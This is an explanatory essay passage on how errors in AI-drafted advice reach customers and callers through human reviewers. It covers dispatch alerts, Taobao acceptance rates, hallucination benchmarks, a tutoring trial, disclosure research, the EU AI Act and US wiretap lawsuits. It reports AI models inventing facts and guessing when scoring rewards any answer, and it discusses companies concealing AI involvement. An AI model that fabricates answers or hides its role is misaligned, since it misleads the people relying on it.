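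Michael Sayre, the department's medical director and a co-author of the Copenhagen trial, had hoped that dispatchers would start using the nurse line at similar rates, but they did not. The differences could mean that some dispatchers were ignoring good prompts, others were following bad ones, or both.

Readily following the AI's advice is also much more dangerous in Seattle than in Copenhagen. A Copenhagen dispatcher who obeyed a false alarm sent an ambulance that might not be needed, but a Seattle dispatcher who follows a wrong prompt may delay the ambulance for a patient who needs it.

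The city lacks the information to tell which dispatchers are right. Beekman reports that the fire department had no measures of whether the AI improved results for callers. According to EMS1, a news site for ambulance staff, a council member pointed out at a meeting that the city doesn't track how long callers wait for an ambulance after a transfer. Sayre nevertheless said in 2025 that the next step was to use the system for more serious calls.

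Errors may also affect some callers more than others. EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that the department began using the prompts without addressing a 2019 memo that warned of bias related to accents, disabilities and race. Lee and colleagues summarise a later analysis from Copenhagen, which found that language barriers were common in calls where the model missed a cardiac arrest. Persuading dispatchers to follow more alerts wouldn't help those callers, because the model produces no alert when it misses an arrest.

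### Counting the good advice that people reject

People who can overrule an AI can reject its mistakes, but they can also reject its correct warnings and lose the benefit. The catch rate, which is the share of false alerts that people reject, doesn't count the correct warnings they reject. A Copenhagen dispatcher who dismissed every alert would have had a perfect catch rate, but the model would have helped nobody.

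The same can happen in a shop's chat service. Suppose ten customers in 10,000 mention an electric shock from a kettle, and the assistant warns the speaker about nine of them. It also raises 90 false warnings, perhaps because customers write that they were "shocked" by the price. Speakers who close every warning without reading it will correctly dismiss the 90 false ones, but nine dangerous kettles will go unreported.

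An organisation therefore needs to count both the wrong advice that speakers accept and the correct advice that they reject, and to weigh each by its consequences. A needless safety report takes a few minutes, while a missed one could lead to an injury. Rejected correct advice is harder to find, because the speaker's log may contain only a closed warning and a normal conversation. Blomberg and colleagues could identify it because a national register recorded which patients had had a cardiac arrest.

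Even then, the count of missed arrests doesn't show how much the warnings helped unless it is compared with a group whose alerts were suppressed. Dispatchers missed 22 arrests despite seeing an alert, but at that group's rate they would have missed about 30. The alerts may have prevented about eight misses, or the difference may be due to chance.

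## How an AI's errors reach the customer

A good warning can fail because the speaker closes it. A wrong suggestion does harm when the speaker, and often the customer too, fails to notice the error. The number of customers who end up with wrong information depends on how often the assistant makes mistakes and how well speakers and customers notice them.

### Where errors begin

Errors can enter at any step between the customer's words and the draft on the screen. The examples in this table involve a customer who bought the cracked kettle and should get a refund.

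| Source of the error | Example | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| A misheard word | On a call, the software transcribes "cracked" as "black", so the assistant drafts an answer about colours | The speaker, who heard the customer |
| A missing record | A colleague promised free collection last week but didn't add it to the customer's file | The customer, who remembers the promise |
| An outdated policy | The shop has extended its limit for faulty goods from 30 to 60 days, but the assistant still searches the old document | A speaker who knows the new rule |
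| An invented fact | The search finds nothing about postage for faulty goods, and the model makes up a £5 charge | A speaker who looks for the charge and can't find it |
| Advice that is right in general but wrong for this person | The draft asks the customer to take the kettle to a post office, but the customer can't leave home | The customer, or a speaker who asks |

A better model would prevent some of these errors. It might detect from the rest of the call that "black" makes no sense, but it couldn't account for a promise that nobody recorded. An outdated policy is particularly hard to spot because the draft agrees with its source, and showing the old document beside the draft would make the mistake more convincing.

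Advice can also be wrong for a particular person even when the model has all the general knowledge it needs. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used AI models to identify a medical condition and decide what to do about it. They did worse than the models alone and no better than people using their ordinary resources. A company that tests its assistant only on complete, neatly written cases could therefore get much better results than its customers do.

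### How often models guess

Models invent facts when they don't know an answer and give one anyway. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from a firm that compares AI models, measures how often this happens. The test has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, on subjects that include business, law and health. It defines the hallucination rate as:

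hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + unanswered questions)

The rate excludes questions the model answered correctly. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate of guessing, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Some other leading models guess far more often. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had reduced the rate from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis measured 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

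A model that knows more can still give more wrong answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in the test at the start of November, with 68% of questions right. Its net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) was 46, so it got about 22% wrong. Judging by its scores, Gemini 4 Carbon got only about 59% right but less than 5% wrong. An assistant built on Carbon might leave speakers without an answer more often, but they would have fewer invented facts to catch.

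Artificial Analysis (2025) explained when it launched the test that scoring without a penalty for wrong answers encourages guessing. A model that doesn't know an answer can earn a point only by guessing. A company would create a similar incentive if it judged its assistant by how often it offered a suggestion.

These rates are not error rates for live assistants, because the test measures what a model can recall, whereas a contact centre's assistant usually has documents to search. Results also depend heavily on the test. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own hallucination figure for Astra was first 4.2% and then 2%.

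A model's tendency to guess matters most when the search finds nothing useful. Suppose this happens with 100 questions out of 1,000, and the model doesn't know the answer to any of them. Speakers will see four invented answers if it guesses 4% of the time, and 59 if it guesses 59% of the time. Telling the model to answer only from the company's documents would probably reduce both numbers, but the company would have to test that with its own questions.

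### How many errors the speaker removes

The speaker's choices determine how many of the assistant's mistakes go any further. Let *e* be the share of suggestions that are wrong. Speakers accept right suggestions at rate *r* and wrong ones at rate *w*. The share of accepted suggestions that are wrong is then:

wrong share = we ÷ (we + r(1 − e))

The numerator counts accepted suggestions that are wrong, and the denominator counts all accepted suggestions. If speakers accept right and wrong suggestions at the same rate, the wrong share is *e*. Even if they reject most suggestions, the ones they send are then no more reliable than the ones they reject.

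Ni and colleagues report figures that can serve as proxies for *r* and *w*. They compared the problem type in the assistant's suggestion with the type the speaker recorded at the end of the chat. Staff used a suggestion in 22.8% of chats where the two matched and in 19.1% of chats where they didn't.

Suppose that a mismatch means an error, and that 100 of every 1,000 suggestions are wrong. At these rates, staff would accept about 19 of the 100 wrong suggestions and 205 of the 900 right ones. Their judgement would reduce the share of wrong suggestions only from 10% of those the AI made to about 8.5% of those they accepted (19 of 224).

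The catch rate in this example is much higher, at 81%, but staff would also reject 77% of the right suggestions. They would avoid most of the errors by not using the assistant much. To bring the share of accepted suggestions that are wrong down to 5% while accepting the same number of right ones, they would have to accept only about 11% of the wrong ones.

The lowest-rated fifth of staff used suggestions in 40.4% of matching chats and 37.0% of mismatching ones, while the top fifth used them in 19.7% and 15.5%. If 10% of suggestions were wrong, wrong ones would make up 9.2% of those the lowest fifth used and 8.0% of those the top fifth used. The lowest fifth, who gained most from the assistant's good advice, would pass on 37 errors per 1,000 suggestions, compared with about 16 for the top fifth, mainly because they used the assistant much more.

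### Why a mismatch is only a rough sign of an error

Ni and colleagues inferred the assistant's category from keywords such as "refund" or "warranty", looking first at the proposed solution and then, if necessary, at the diagnosis. About 7% of suggestions contained none of their keywords and counted as mismatches. Generic suggestions such as "How may I help you?", which a speaker could send without misinforming anyone, also counted as mismatches unless the customer was making contact for the first time.

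Staff used suggestions in 21.5% of all chats, so about a third of chats must have counted as mismatches. That count is too crude to use as an error rate. The 10% in the calculation is an assumption, and the real rate could be higher or lower.

The assistant can also be wrong in a case that counts as a match. Most of the problems concerned refunds, so the assistant and the speaker could agree on the category even if the assistant wrongly suggested refusing the refund. Speakers could also see the assistant's diagnosis before they chose the final category. A speaker who believed a wrong diagnosis might record it as the customer's problem, and the mistake would then count as a match.

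Harmless mismatches could make staff look worse at spotting errors than they were, and hidden errors could make them look better. Staff also edited the suggestion in about a fifth of the chats where they used one, and some of those edits may have corrected a mistake. The Taobao figures therefore illustrate how the formula works, but they don't establish how many customers received wrong information.

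### Quick decisions and busy periods

Across about 74,000 chats, Taobao's staff took six to eight seconds to make a decision, which left them little time to tell good suggestions from bad ones. They made only two or three mouse clicks on average, so they probably looked up very little, although some will have known the answer already.

Over the four-week experiment, staff sent unaltered suggestions in a growing share of chats, while the share with edited suggestions stayed about the same. Staff may have learned that the assistant was usually right, or they may have begun reading its suggestions less closely. The records don't show which explanation is correct.

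Of the 834 staff in Alibaba's survey five months later, 66.9% said they tended to follow the assistant during peak hours or periods of heavy work, and only 8.8% during quieter periods. More than half (52.4%) said they followed it in complex cases that required the customer's history, compared with 28.2% for simple cases. Staff most welcome help in those situations, but they have less time to check it when they are hurried, and there is more for the assistant to miss in a complex case.

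It is unclear whether Taobao's staff relied on the assistant more when they were busy, as they said in the survey. During the experiment, their use of it fell by about 0.6 percentage points for each extra chat they had open. But a busy hour isn't the same as having many chats open, and staff may have misjudged their habits or changed them by the time of the survey.

If staff accept more of the AI's suggestions during a rush, both right and wrong, more mistakes will reach customers even if staff judgement is as good as usual. Even a clear rise in use wouldn't prove that busy staff were worse at spotting errors. To show that, researchers would have to compare how often staff accepted right and wrong suggestions at busy and quiet times.

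Of the 35 respondents in the top performance rank who added a written comment, about half raised concerns about accuracy.

### When a tutor must approve every message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes a British trial in which Google's LearnLM model drafted messages to mathematics students, and tutors had to review and approve each one before it was sent. The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five schools. All 17 tutors were qualified teachers.

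The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive pre-written hints when they got a question wrong. The other 74 received tutoring by chat. For each tutoring session, the platform chose at random whether the tutor would write the messages or supervise LearnLM.

LearnLM produced 3,617 drafts, and tutors sent 74.4% of them unedited. Half of the tutors' edits changed 59 characters or fewer. The researchers classified 44.3% of edits as changes to the pace of the lesson, 33.6% as improvements to factual or contextual clarity, and 19.5% as changes in tone.

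Many of the tutors' edits to the pace corrected advice that was right in general but wrong for a particular student. After a student answered correctly, LearnLM often asked another question about their reasoning. This can be good teaching, but some students already understood and wanted to move on. One tutor said that students "just got frustrated", and all five tutors interviewed raised this problem.

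The researchers reported factual errors in five of the trial's drafts, or 0.1% of the total. One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 instead of 3. Two misstated the answer option a student had chosen, one referred to three numbers when there were two, and one included the Chinese word for "triangle". The tutors corrected all five before sending the messages.

The true number of errors may be higher. The paper describes an audit of every draft, but its results describe tutors searching the 926 drafts they had edited or rewritten. The researchers counted the other 2,691 as approvals and describe no separate search for mistakes in them. Any error that a tutor failed to notice would be among those approvals.

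The trial therefore cannot show how well the tutors caught errors. If LearnLM made only five errors, the tutors caught all of them, but if another 20 reached students, the tutors caught only 20%. This search would have found five in either case. Measuring the catch rate would require a test with errors planted in advance.

LearnLM also had unusually good information. The platform supplied the question, the student's wrong answer, the likely misunderstanding and an explanation of the correct answer. An assistant that has to find a customer's order and interpret a returns policy would probably make more mistakes.

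The table shows how well students did after each kind of help. The brackets give 95% credible intervals, the ranges that have a 95% probability of containing the true value under the researchers' statistical model.

| Outcome | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with tutor approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the same question correctly on the second try | 65.4% (63.8–66.9) | 91.2% (88.5–93.6) | 93.0% (90.4–95.3) |
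| Answered at least one later question in the unit correctly | 86.8% (85.7–88.0) | 94.9% (92.6–96.8) | 95.4% (93.1–97.1) |
| Answered the first question in the next unit correctly | 56.2% (54.2–58.2) | 60.7% (55.8–65.4) | 66.2% (61.1–71.2) |

Supervised LearnLM and human tutors working alone were both much better than hints at helping students correct a mistake. On this measure, supervised LearnLM scored 1.8 percentage points higher than the human tutors (interval −1.7 to 5.4). Its advantage on the second outcome was 0.4 points (interval −2.5 to 3.3).

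LearnLM's advantage was largest on the next topic, at 5.5 points. The interval ran from −1.4 to 12.4, so supervised LearnLM was probably better but may have made no difference. The true uncertainty could be greater because the researchers, although they adjusted for students' earlier performance, appear to have treated several sessions with the same student as independent evidence.

These results suggest that students can learn about as well from supervised drafts as from a human tutor, at least in the short term. If tutors missed some errors, the harm was not large enough to make the average result worse. A student may recover from one bad question in a mathematics lesson, but a single wrong answer about a medicine or a refund deadline could matter much more.

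Approval may also become less careful as the workload grows, because a tutor with more conversations has less time to read each draft. When asked for LearnLM's most useful feature, 82.4% of tutors chose support for several students at the same time. In an informal test after the trial, tutors handled more conversations at once with LearnLM than without it. An approval process that works in a small trial may therefore catch fewer errors once managers raise the workload.

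### One wrong rule in many conversations

People also give customers wrong information when no AI is advising them. If 1,000 speakers each answer one customer's question about the same rule, and 2% of them misremember it, about 20 customers will get a wrong answer.

Suppose the assistant has the rule wrong and speakers accept the error at the 19.1% rate from Taobao. The error will then reach about 191 customers. About 16 more will get a wrong answer from speakers who ignored the assistant but misremembered the rule.

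If speakers instead sent the wrong draft as often as the British tutors sent drafts unedited, the assistant would misinform 744 customers. Careful speakers would send it less often, because the tutors' 74.4% covers good drafts as well as bad ones. But one mistake by the assistant could still misinform many customers in a service where people approve most drafts.

The comparison so far leaves out that the assistant will also correct some of the speakers' own mistakes. Suppose customers ask 1,000 questions about each of 100 rules, and speakers misremember each rule 2% of the time. Without an assistant, the speakers will misinform 2,000 customers in total. With an assistant that has 98 of the rules right and two wrong, and with the acceptance rates from Taobao, the total falls slightly, to about 1,930. But more than 400 of those customers are misinformed about the two rules the assistant has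 wrong, which is about ten times as many as before.

With five wrong rules instead of two, the total rises to about 2,500. The assistant reduces the total in this example only if fewer than about 2.4% of its rules are wrong. That threshold is close to the speakers' own error rate, because they are only slightly better than chance at choosing which suggestions to accept. A workforce that often misremembers rules would benefit even from a less accurate assistant.

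Shared errors also make it less useful to ask a second time. If these customers asked another speaker, probably none of the 20 whose speakers misremembered the rule would get the same wrong answer, but about 36 of the 191 whom the assistant misinformed would. Those 36 would have good reason to believe the answer, since two people had given it to them.

A shared error is easier to fix once someone finds it, because correcting one document can correct every later draft. A manager would have to find each of the 20 forgetful speakers. But until someone finds the shared error, the assistant will keep offering the wrong rule in every relevant conversation.

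### When customers say less

If the speaker passes on an AI's error, the customer may still catch it. Customers can correct a wrong order number or explain that they can't leave home. They are less likely to recognise an outdated policy or an invented charge, because they expect the shop to know its own rules.

Taobao's customers wrote shorter messages when staff used the assistant, especially at the start of the chat, when staff were trying to identify the problem. Using suggestions in every chat would have shortened customers' messages at that stage by an estimated 1.3 Chinese characters, a noticeable reduction given that messages average about nine characters over a whole chat. The estimated reductions in later stages were 0.3 to 0.4 characters.

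Suppose speakers send customers 19 wrong suggestions from the assistant, and customers normally expose six of them by mentioning something that doesn't fit. If customers write less and expose only four, 15 leave with a wrong answer instead of 13, even though neither the assistant nor the speakers have become less accurate.

An error can also look like good service when the customer quickly agrees with it. Ni and colleagues treated a problem as identified once the customer confirmed it. If a hurried customer agrees with a wrong diagnosis, the company's data will show that the speaker identified the problem quickly. The company needs other evidence, such as what happened to the order afterwards, to find out whether the diagnosis was right.

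### Errors that return as training data

A wrong answer can affect later conversations if the company trains its next model on the chat. Alibaba trained its assistant on service chats, order details and customer information. Once staff use such an assistant, some answers in new chats will come from the AI, including some that nobody checked properly.

In the example with 1,000 questions about one rule, staff working alone would add about 20 wrong answers to the training data, and staff using the faulty assistant would add about 207. Most of the answers would still be right, so a new model might not repeat the mistake, but it would be trained on many more wrong answers.

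The way a company selects its training data could make this worse. Suppose it keeps only chats in which the speaker accepted a suggestion, on the theory that people accept good ones. It would then keep the 191 chats with the assistant's wrong answer and discard the 809 in which the speaker ignored it, nearly all of which would contain the right answer. Selecting chats with high customer ratings might not help much, because customers can be pleased with a polite answer without knowing it is wrong.

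Four weeks at Taobao was too short a period to show whether errors returned in this way. The software company's assistant showed no sign of a general decline, but a few wrong answers could become more common without changing average productivity.

A company can reduce the risk by checking old chats against its current rules before training on them. It can also label the messages that the assistant wrote, so that it doesn't train the next model on them as if they were independent human answers. Labeling is fairly easy when a speaker clicks to send a draft, but much harder on the telephone, where there is no click to record.

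## What the person on the other end assumes and is told

A customer can catch an error that the speaker has missed, but is unlikely to look for an AI's mistakes without knowing that an AI is involved. On the telephone, the customer hears only a human voice. Psychologists have studied the extreme version of this arrangement, in which a person says only what another person or a machine tells them to say.

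### A man who spoke a boy's words

In the late 1970s the psychologist Stanley Milgram, known for his obedience experiments, began to study conversations in which one person secretly speaks through another. The hidden person talks into a microphone, and the visible one hears the words through a small earpiece and repeats them almost at once. Milgram called the combination a *cyranoid*, after the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which a poet gives a handsome but inarticulate nobleman the words to woo a woman. In one pilot study, teachers interviewed 11- and 12-year-old children who were repeating Milgram's answers, and none of the teachers noticed. Corti (2015), in *Developing the cyranoid method of mediated interpersonal communication*, reports that Milgram died in 1984 without formally publishing this work.

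*No one noticed when this man's speech was fed to him* (Jarrett, 2015) describes two replications by Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie of the London School of Economics. In the first, 40 people each spent ten minutes getting to know a 26-year-old man. With half of them, he repeated the words of a 23-year-old woman in the next room. A few people in both groups wondered whether he was following a script, but nobody guessed that he was hearing his lines over a radio.

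In the second, small panels questioned either a 37-year-old man or a 12-year-old boy about himself and about science, literature, history and current affairs. Some panels heard the interviewee's own answers. Others heard the boy voicing the man's answers, or the man voicing the boy's. When the researchers asked directly, one panel member in 17 thought someone had fed the interviewee his answers, both when someone had and when nobody had.

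The panels did notice that some answers were weak. They rated the man lower when he voiced the boy's words than when he spoke for himself, but they didn't doubt that the words were his. A customer who hears a speaker repeat an AI's odd answer may likewise conclude that the speaker is careless or poorly trained.

### When a chatbot supplies the words

Corti and Gillespie then replaced the hidden person with a chatbot and called the result an *echoborg*. *A truly human interface* (2015) reports three studies with ten-minute conversations. In each study, some participants read the chatbot's replies on a screen, while others sat opposite a woman who said them aloud.

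| What participants knew | Result with replies on a screen | Result with replies spoken by a person |
|---|---|---|
| One of their two conversation partners was a chatbot and the other a human | 21 of 21 identified the human | 18 of 20 identified the human |
| Their partner was either relaying a chatbot's words or pretending to be a chatbot | 11 of 30 thought the partner was pretending | 22 of 28 thought the partner was pretending |
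| Nothing about chatbots; they expected to meet another participant | 14 of 21 felt they had talked to a machine | 3 of 20 felt they had talked to a machine |

When a human spoke a chatbot's lines, people who were looking for a machine could still detect it, although they rated the chatbot as more human-like than when its lines appeared on a screen (4.1 out of 10 compared with 2.1). Most people who had no reason to look didn't suspect a machine.

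Of the 20 unsuspecting people who met the woman, 15 thought she was acting or giving scripted answers. The group also felt less comfortable than those who read the replies on a screen. Some noticed the chatbot's failings but attributed them to the woman, guessing that the study was about how people treat someone who is shy or has a disability.

This group had only 20 people, so the true share who would suspect a machine could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Being in a laboratory may also have made people more likely to suspect acting. But the chatbots were very primitive. One of them, Cleverbot, reused replies from its past online conversations, and the researchers had to give it fixed answers about its name, job and home town because it had no consistent identity. Replies also took about four to six seconds. Today's language models would give a listener far fewer clues, and a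 speaker who chooses and rewords suggestions would remove some of the clues that remain.

In written conversations, people now often make the opposite mistake and take a human for an AI. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues that compared AI with human advisers, 94% of the people who talked to the AI recognised it as one. But 53% of those who talked to a human also thought it was an AI, so their guesses were no better than chance. A human name at the top of a chat window may therefore reassure customers less than a human voice does.

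### The wrong kind of doubt

A listener who believes that the words are the speaker's own will look for the kinds of mistakes a person makes. For example, a customer might suspect that an employee has misremembered the returns policy and ask, "Are you sure?" That question is sensible if the employee is relying on memory, but an employee who answers by rereading the AI's draft will repeat any mistake in it.

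People also assume that someone who has been listening has taken in everything they said. The person receiving the AI's advice may have done so, but the advice may be based on much less. The Salesforce demonstration system keeps only the last 60 seconds of a call, so the assistant no longer has what a customer said two minutes ago about the crack in the kettle, and the customer has no reason to repeat it.

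The speaker's own doubts can normally help a listener, but a speaker who passes on an AI's error in good faith has no doubts to reveal. Jones and colleagues found that human advisers were least persuasive when they argued for false claims that they also thought were false. The effect wasn't consistent, because on the last question advisers did no better arguing for their own original answer than against it.

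In an experiment in Corti's thesis, people were more likely to try to clear up misunderstandings with a chatbot when a human appeared to be doing the talking. If that also holds for live assistance, customers who think they are dealing with a machine may let pass misunderstandings they would have corrected with a person. A notice that made the speaker seem to be only relaying a machine's words could then lead customers to catch fewer errors.

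### Replies that come too fast

Customers sometimes suspect they are talking to a machine when a human is replying. In Zhang and Narayandas's field experiment, some customers took an employee's very fast replies after a chatbot had failed as a sign that they were still talking to the bot, and their irritation with it carried over to the employee. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary, longer delays before the employee's replies helped rebuild trust and improved customers' mood.

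These customers were wrong to think an AI was sending the messages, but an AI may have helped write them. A company that adds a delay to make its staff seem more human would correct that mistake but hide the AI's part in the writing. The delay would at least serve the customer too if the speaker used the extra seconds to check the draft.

### How disclosure affects trust

Companies have a commercial reason not to disclose that they use AI, because people tend to think less of those who admit it. Schilke and Reimann tested this in 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of research summaries, reports that disclosure in these experiments consistently lowered trust in individuals and organisations, because people saw AI use as less legitimate. Trust fell less among people who liked AI or had confidence in its accuracy. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) notes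 that trust fell whether or not people already suspected that AI was involved.

*LLM or Human?* also describes a study by Rae in which readers trusted the quality of a text equally with or without an AI label, but thought that a writer who had used AI was less qualified and had made less effort. A speaker who discloses an AI's help might similarly lose authority, even though the answer is no worse.

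A short label may also suggest more automation than there is. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) cites a paper by Altay and Gilardi whose title states that people doubt headlines labelled as AI-generated "because they assume full AI automation". A customer who hears "this call uses AI" could conclude that the employee is only reading from a screen, even if the employee has rejected the last three suggestions.

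Not disclosing an AI's help also carries a risk. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) points out that readers may credit a human with text that an AI wrote, then think worse of that person when they learn the truth. A company that says nothing avoids this penalty only until customers find out.

Most of these experiments concern finished work such as texts, adverts and paintings, so they are only an indirect guide to live assistance. A customer on the telephone can ask questions, hears a person respond and cares mainly about the outcome, such as getting a refund. The loss of trust could be smaller in that setting, or larger if the customer has just had to get past a chatbot to reach a person. An experiment on live calls would have to tell only some callers about the assistant, then record whether those callers challenged wrong answers more often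 than the others did, without also challenging right answers more often.

### European disclosure rules

European Union law mostly leaves the company to decide whether to tell the person on the other end about the AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required providers, the organisations that develop or sell AI systems, to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of official answers, explains that this duty covers only direct interaction, so it doesn't apply when the AI communicates through a human intermediary.

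The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give customer service staff who use AI tools to help them communicate as an example of indirect interaction, a case almost identical to live assistance. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

The guidelines warn companies not to use the exclusion to avoid disclosure merely because a human could step in. Where a service mixes AI and human messages, customers must know which ones come from the AI, unless humans have "properly reviewed" and sent them as the main participants in the conversation. This condition matters most when a person approves the AI's drafts before they are sent. A tutor who reads each draft and corrects the lesson's pace would seem to meet it, while someone who approves drafts without reading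 them probably wouldn't.

It is unclear how much human review is enough. For a different duty, which covers published text on matters of public interest, the Commission describes human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge, and says a spelling check doesn't count. If a court applied a similar standard to conversations, glancing at a refund decision for a few seconds might not be enough.

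The duty could apply again if the assistant also contacts the customer itself. A tool that sends a voucher during a call and can answer questions about it is interacting directly with the customer, even though a human is still on the line. A one-way message with a tracking link is less likely to count as direct interaction, because the guidelines require a two-way exchange.

Another paragraph of Article 50 can apply even when a human does all the talking. An organisation that uses AI to recognise people's emotions, for example to warn the speaker that a caller sounds angry, must tell those people that the system is operating. It doesn't have to explain why. So a caller in Europe may have a right to know that software is analysing their tone of voice, but this Article doesn't require anyone to tell them that it also drafted the speaker's reply. Breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up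 to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

The Commission says the main duty exists to help people avoid overreliance and adjust their trust. A customer who hears an AI's answer from an employee could need that help as much as one who reads it in a chatbot. The exclusion makes sense only if the employee supplies the judgement that the customer can't. That is doubtful when staff send the AI's right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate.

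California's bot-disclosure law, as passed in 2018, wouldn't normally cover live assistance either. It forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote, and it defines a bot as an online account that operates wholly or almost wholly without a person. An employee who reads and sends the messages doesn't fit that definition, and an ordinary telephone call isn't an online account. Other states word their laws differently, so this may not hold elsewhere.

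### American lawsuits over AI that listens

Disclosure rules depend on who talks to the customer, but an assistant that never does so can still violate wiretapping laws, because those laws depend on who listens. Most of the American lawsuits rely on the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a decades-old law against eavesdropping. One section prohibits outsiders from reading a communication in transit without consent, and another prohibits anyone from recording a confidential conversation unless all parties agree.

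*Ambriz v. Google* is the case closest to live assistance. The plaintiffs had called businesses that used Google's contact-centre software, which can answer callers itself or help a human employee with transcripts and suggested replies. They said they had never agreed to let Google transcribe or analyse their calls. The federal court for northern California dismissed their first complaint in its *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* but let them rewrite it.

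On 10 February 2025, the court let a revised version go ahead. The main question was whether Google counted as an outsider or as a tool of the business that the customer had called. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025), an account by a law firm, explains the two tests that courts have used:

- Under the *extension test*, a software company is an outsider only if it uses the conversation for purposes of its own.
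- Under the *capability test*, it is an outsider if it could do so, whether or not it does.

The court chose the capability test. Google's terms allowed it to use call data for its own purposes if the business gave permission, and the court held that this was enough for the claim to proceed. Google also argued that the complaint didn't show anyone had read the calls in transit. The court disagreed, because the plaintiffs had described software that transcribed calls, identified what callers wanted and suggested guidance, all in real time. A live assistant can't give timely advice without doing these things, so vendors can't easily avoid this part of the law by changing their designs.

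The case is unresolved. MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026) reports that Google asked the court in June to dismiss a third amended complaint. Google argued that Home Depot, Uber, Discover and Verizon had told callers that outside service providers record and assist with calls, and that Google requires all its customers to give such notices. MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs replied in August that Google can't rely on consent from other companies' policies. Google responded on 10 September (MLex, *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case*, 2026), and the motion was still pending then.

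Other courts have disagreed about similar software. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) describes two rulings. In November 2025, a court in southern California applied the capability test and let a claim proceed against Invoca, whose software analyses customers' calls. In January 2026, a court in Illinois dismissed a claim against the telephone platform RingCentral and its customer Heartland Dental, although RingCentral's AI transcribed and analysed calls as they happened. The court reasoned that this was part of the ordinary business of an AI-powered telephone service.

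The Illinois plaintiff had sued only under the federal Wiretap Act, which has an exception for a communications provider's ordinary business. That law also generally allows interception if one party consents, and the company that installs an assistant is a party to its own calls. California requires everyone to consent, which is much harder to meet, so the same assistant may be lawful on a call in one state and lead to a lawsuit in another.

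Plaintiffs in federal court must also show a concrete injury. *The Collapse of Capability Theory*, by Aiello, contrasts *Ambriz* with *Popa v. Microsoft*, in which a federal appeals court found that routine website tracking had caused no actual harm. In July 2026, a court dismissed a complaint about Google's Gemini features in email, chat and meetings, partly because the plaintiffs couldn't identify any personal information that the AI had accessed. The plaintiffs have since amended the complaint. A caller who gave an employee card details or described an illness would find it easier to identify the personal information that the software had captured.

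Law360's *Calif. Gov. Pushes For More In Signing Bill Limiting CIPA Suits* reports that California's governor has approved a ban on private lawsuits under one provision of the Act and asked legislators to extend the ban to more website-tracking claims. The focus on websites suggests that lawsuits over telephone calls will continue.

Telling callers that a call may be recorded might not be enough to obtain their consent. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a new lawsuit by a woman who called a Chipotle restaurant and reached a voice agent run by SoundHound. She was told that the call would be recorded, but argues that she wasn't told an outside AI company was receiving her words and using them to improve its products. The AI answered that call, but the same objection applies to an assistant that listens while a human talks.

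A company that ran its assistant without an outside vendor would avoid the argument about outsiders, but it would still need consent to record confidential calls in California. A company that uses a vendor can name it and say that its AI analyses the call. Neither step tells callers that the employee's answers may come from the AI. Google says its notice mentions providers that "record and assist with" calls, but few callers would take that to mean that software is drafting what the employee says.

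### Should listeners be told?

There is a stronger case for telling people that an outside company's AI is listening, because they can then decide what to reveal. A caller might send a medical detail by letter instead, or ask whether the company can switch the assistant off. The notice is only useful if it comes before the conversation, because a caller can't take back a card number they have already given.

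Telling the person on the other end that the speaker's words may come from an AI is harder to justify as a way of catching errors. It could prompt a customer to repeat a fact that the assistant may have missed, or to ask the speaker to check the actual policy. But it could also lead the customer to doubt correct advice. On an emergency line, the announcement would take several seconds, and a caller who stops to ask whether the instructions for chest compressions came from a computer delays treatment the patient needs immediately.

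Notices also lose their effect when repeated. The Commission's guidelines warn of "banner blindness", in which people see so many notices that they stop paying attention to them. Most callers have heard the recording announcement hundreds of times, and a sentence about AI on every call would soon be just as familiar. Like the general warnings on speakers' own screens, it also wouldn't point to any particular answer.

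For chatbots and other AI that talks to people directly, the Commission considers one prominent notice sufficient in most cases, but expects reminders in riskier settings such as health advice, financial advice and complaints. Companies could voluntarily do something similar with live assistants, and save the explanation for decisions that matter. With the cracked kettle, the speaker could say, "Our system is treating this as a change of mind, which would put you outside the 14 days. Is that why you're returning it?" The customer then learns where the answer came from and which fact it depends on, and can reply that the kettle is cracked. This takes a few seconds and doesn't require the customer to know anything about AI. No one has tested whether customers would catch more errors this way. The speaker would also have to read the draft closely enough to spot the assumption behind it.

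## Who is responsible for what is said

If neither the speaker nor the customer notices a mistake, someone still has to bear the loss. Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle is about to go abroad and asks whether the return can wait. The assistant drafts a reply that gives the customer 90 days to return faulty goods, and the speaker sends it, but the shop's limit is 30 days. When the customer brings the kettle back on day 52, the shop refuses the refund, and the customer loses £40.

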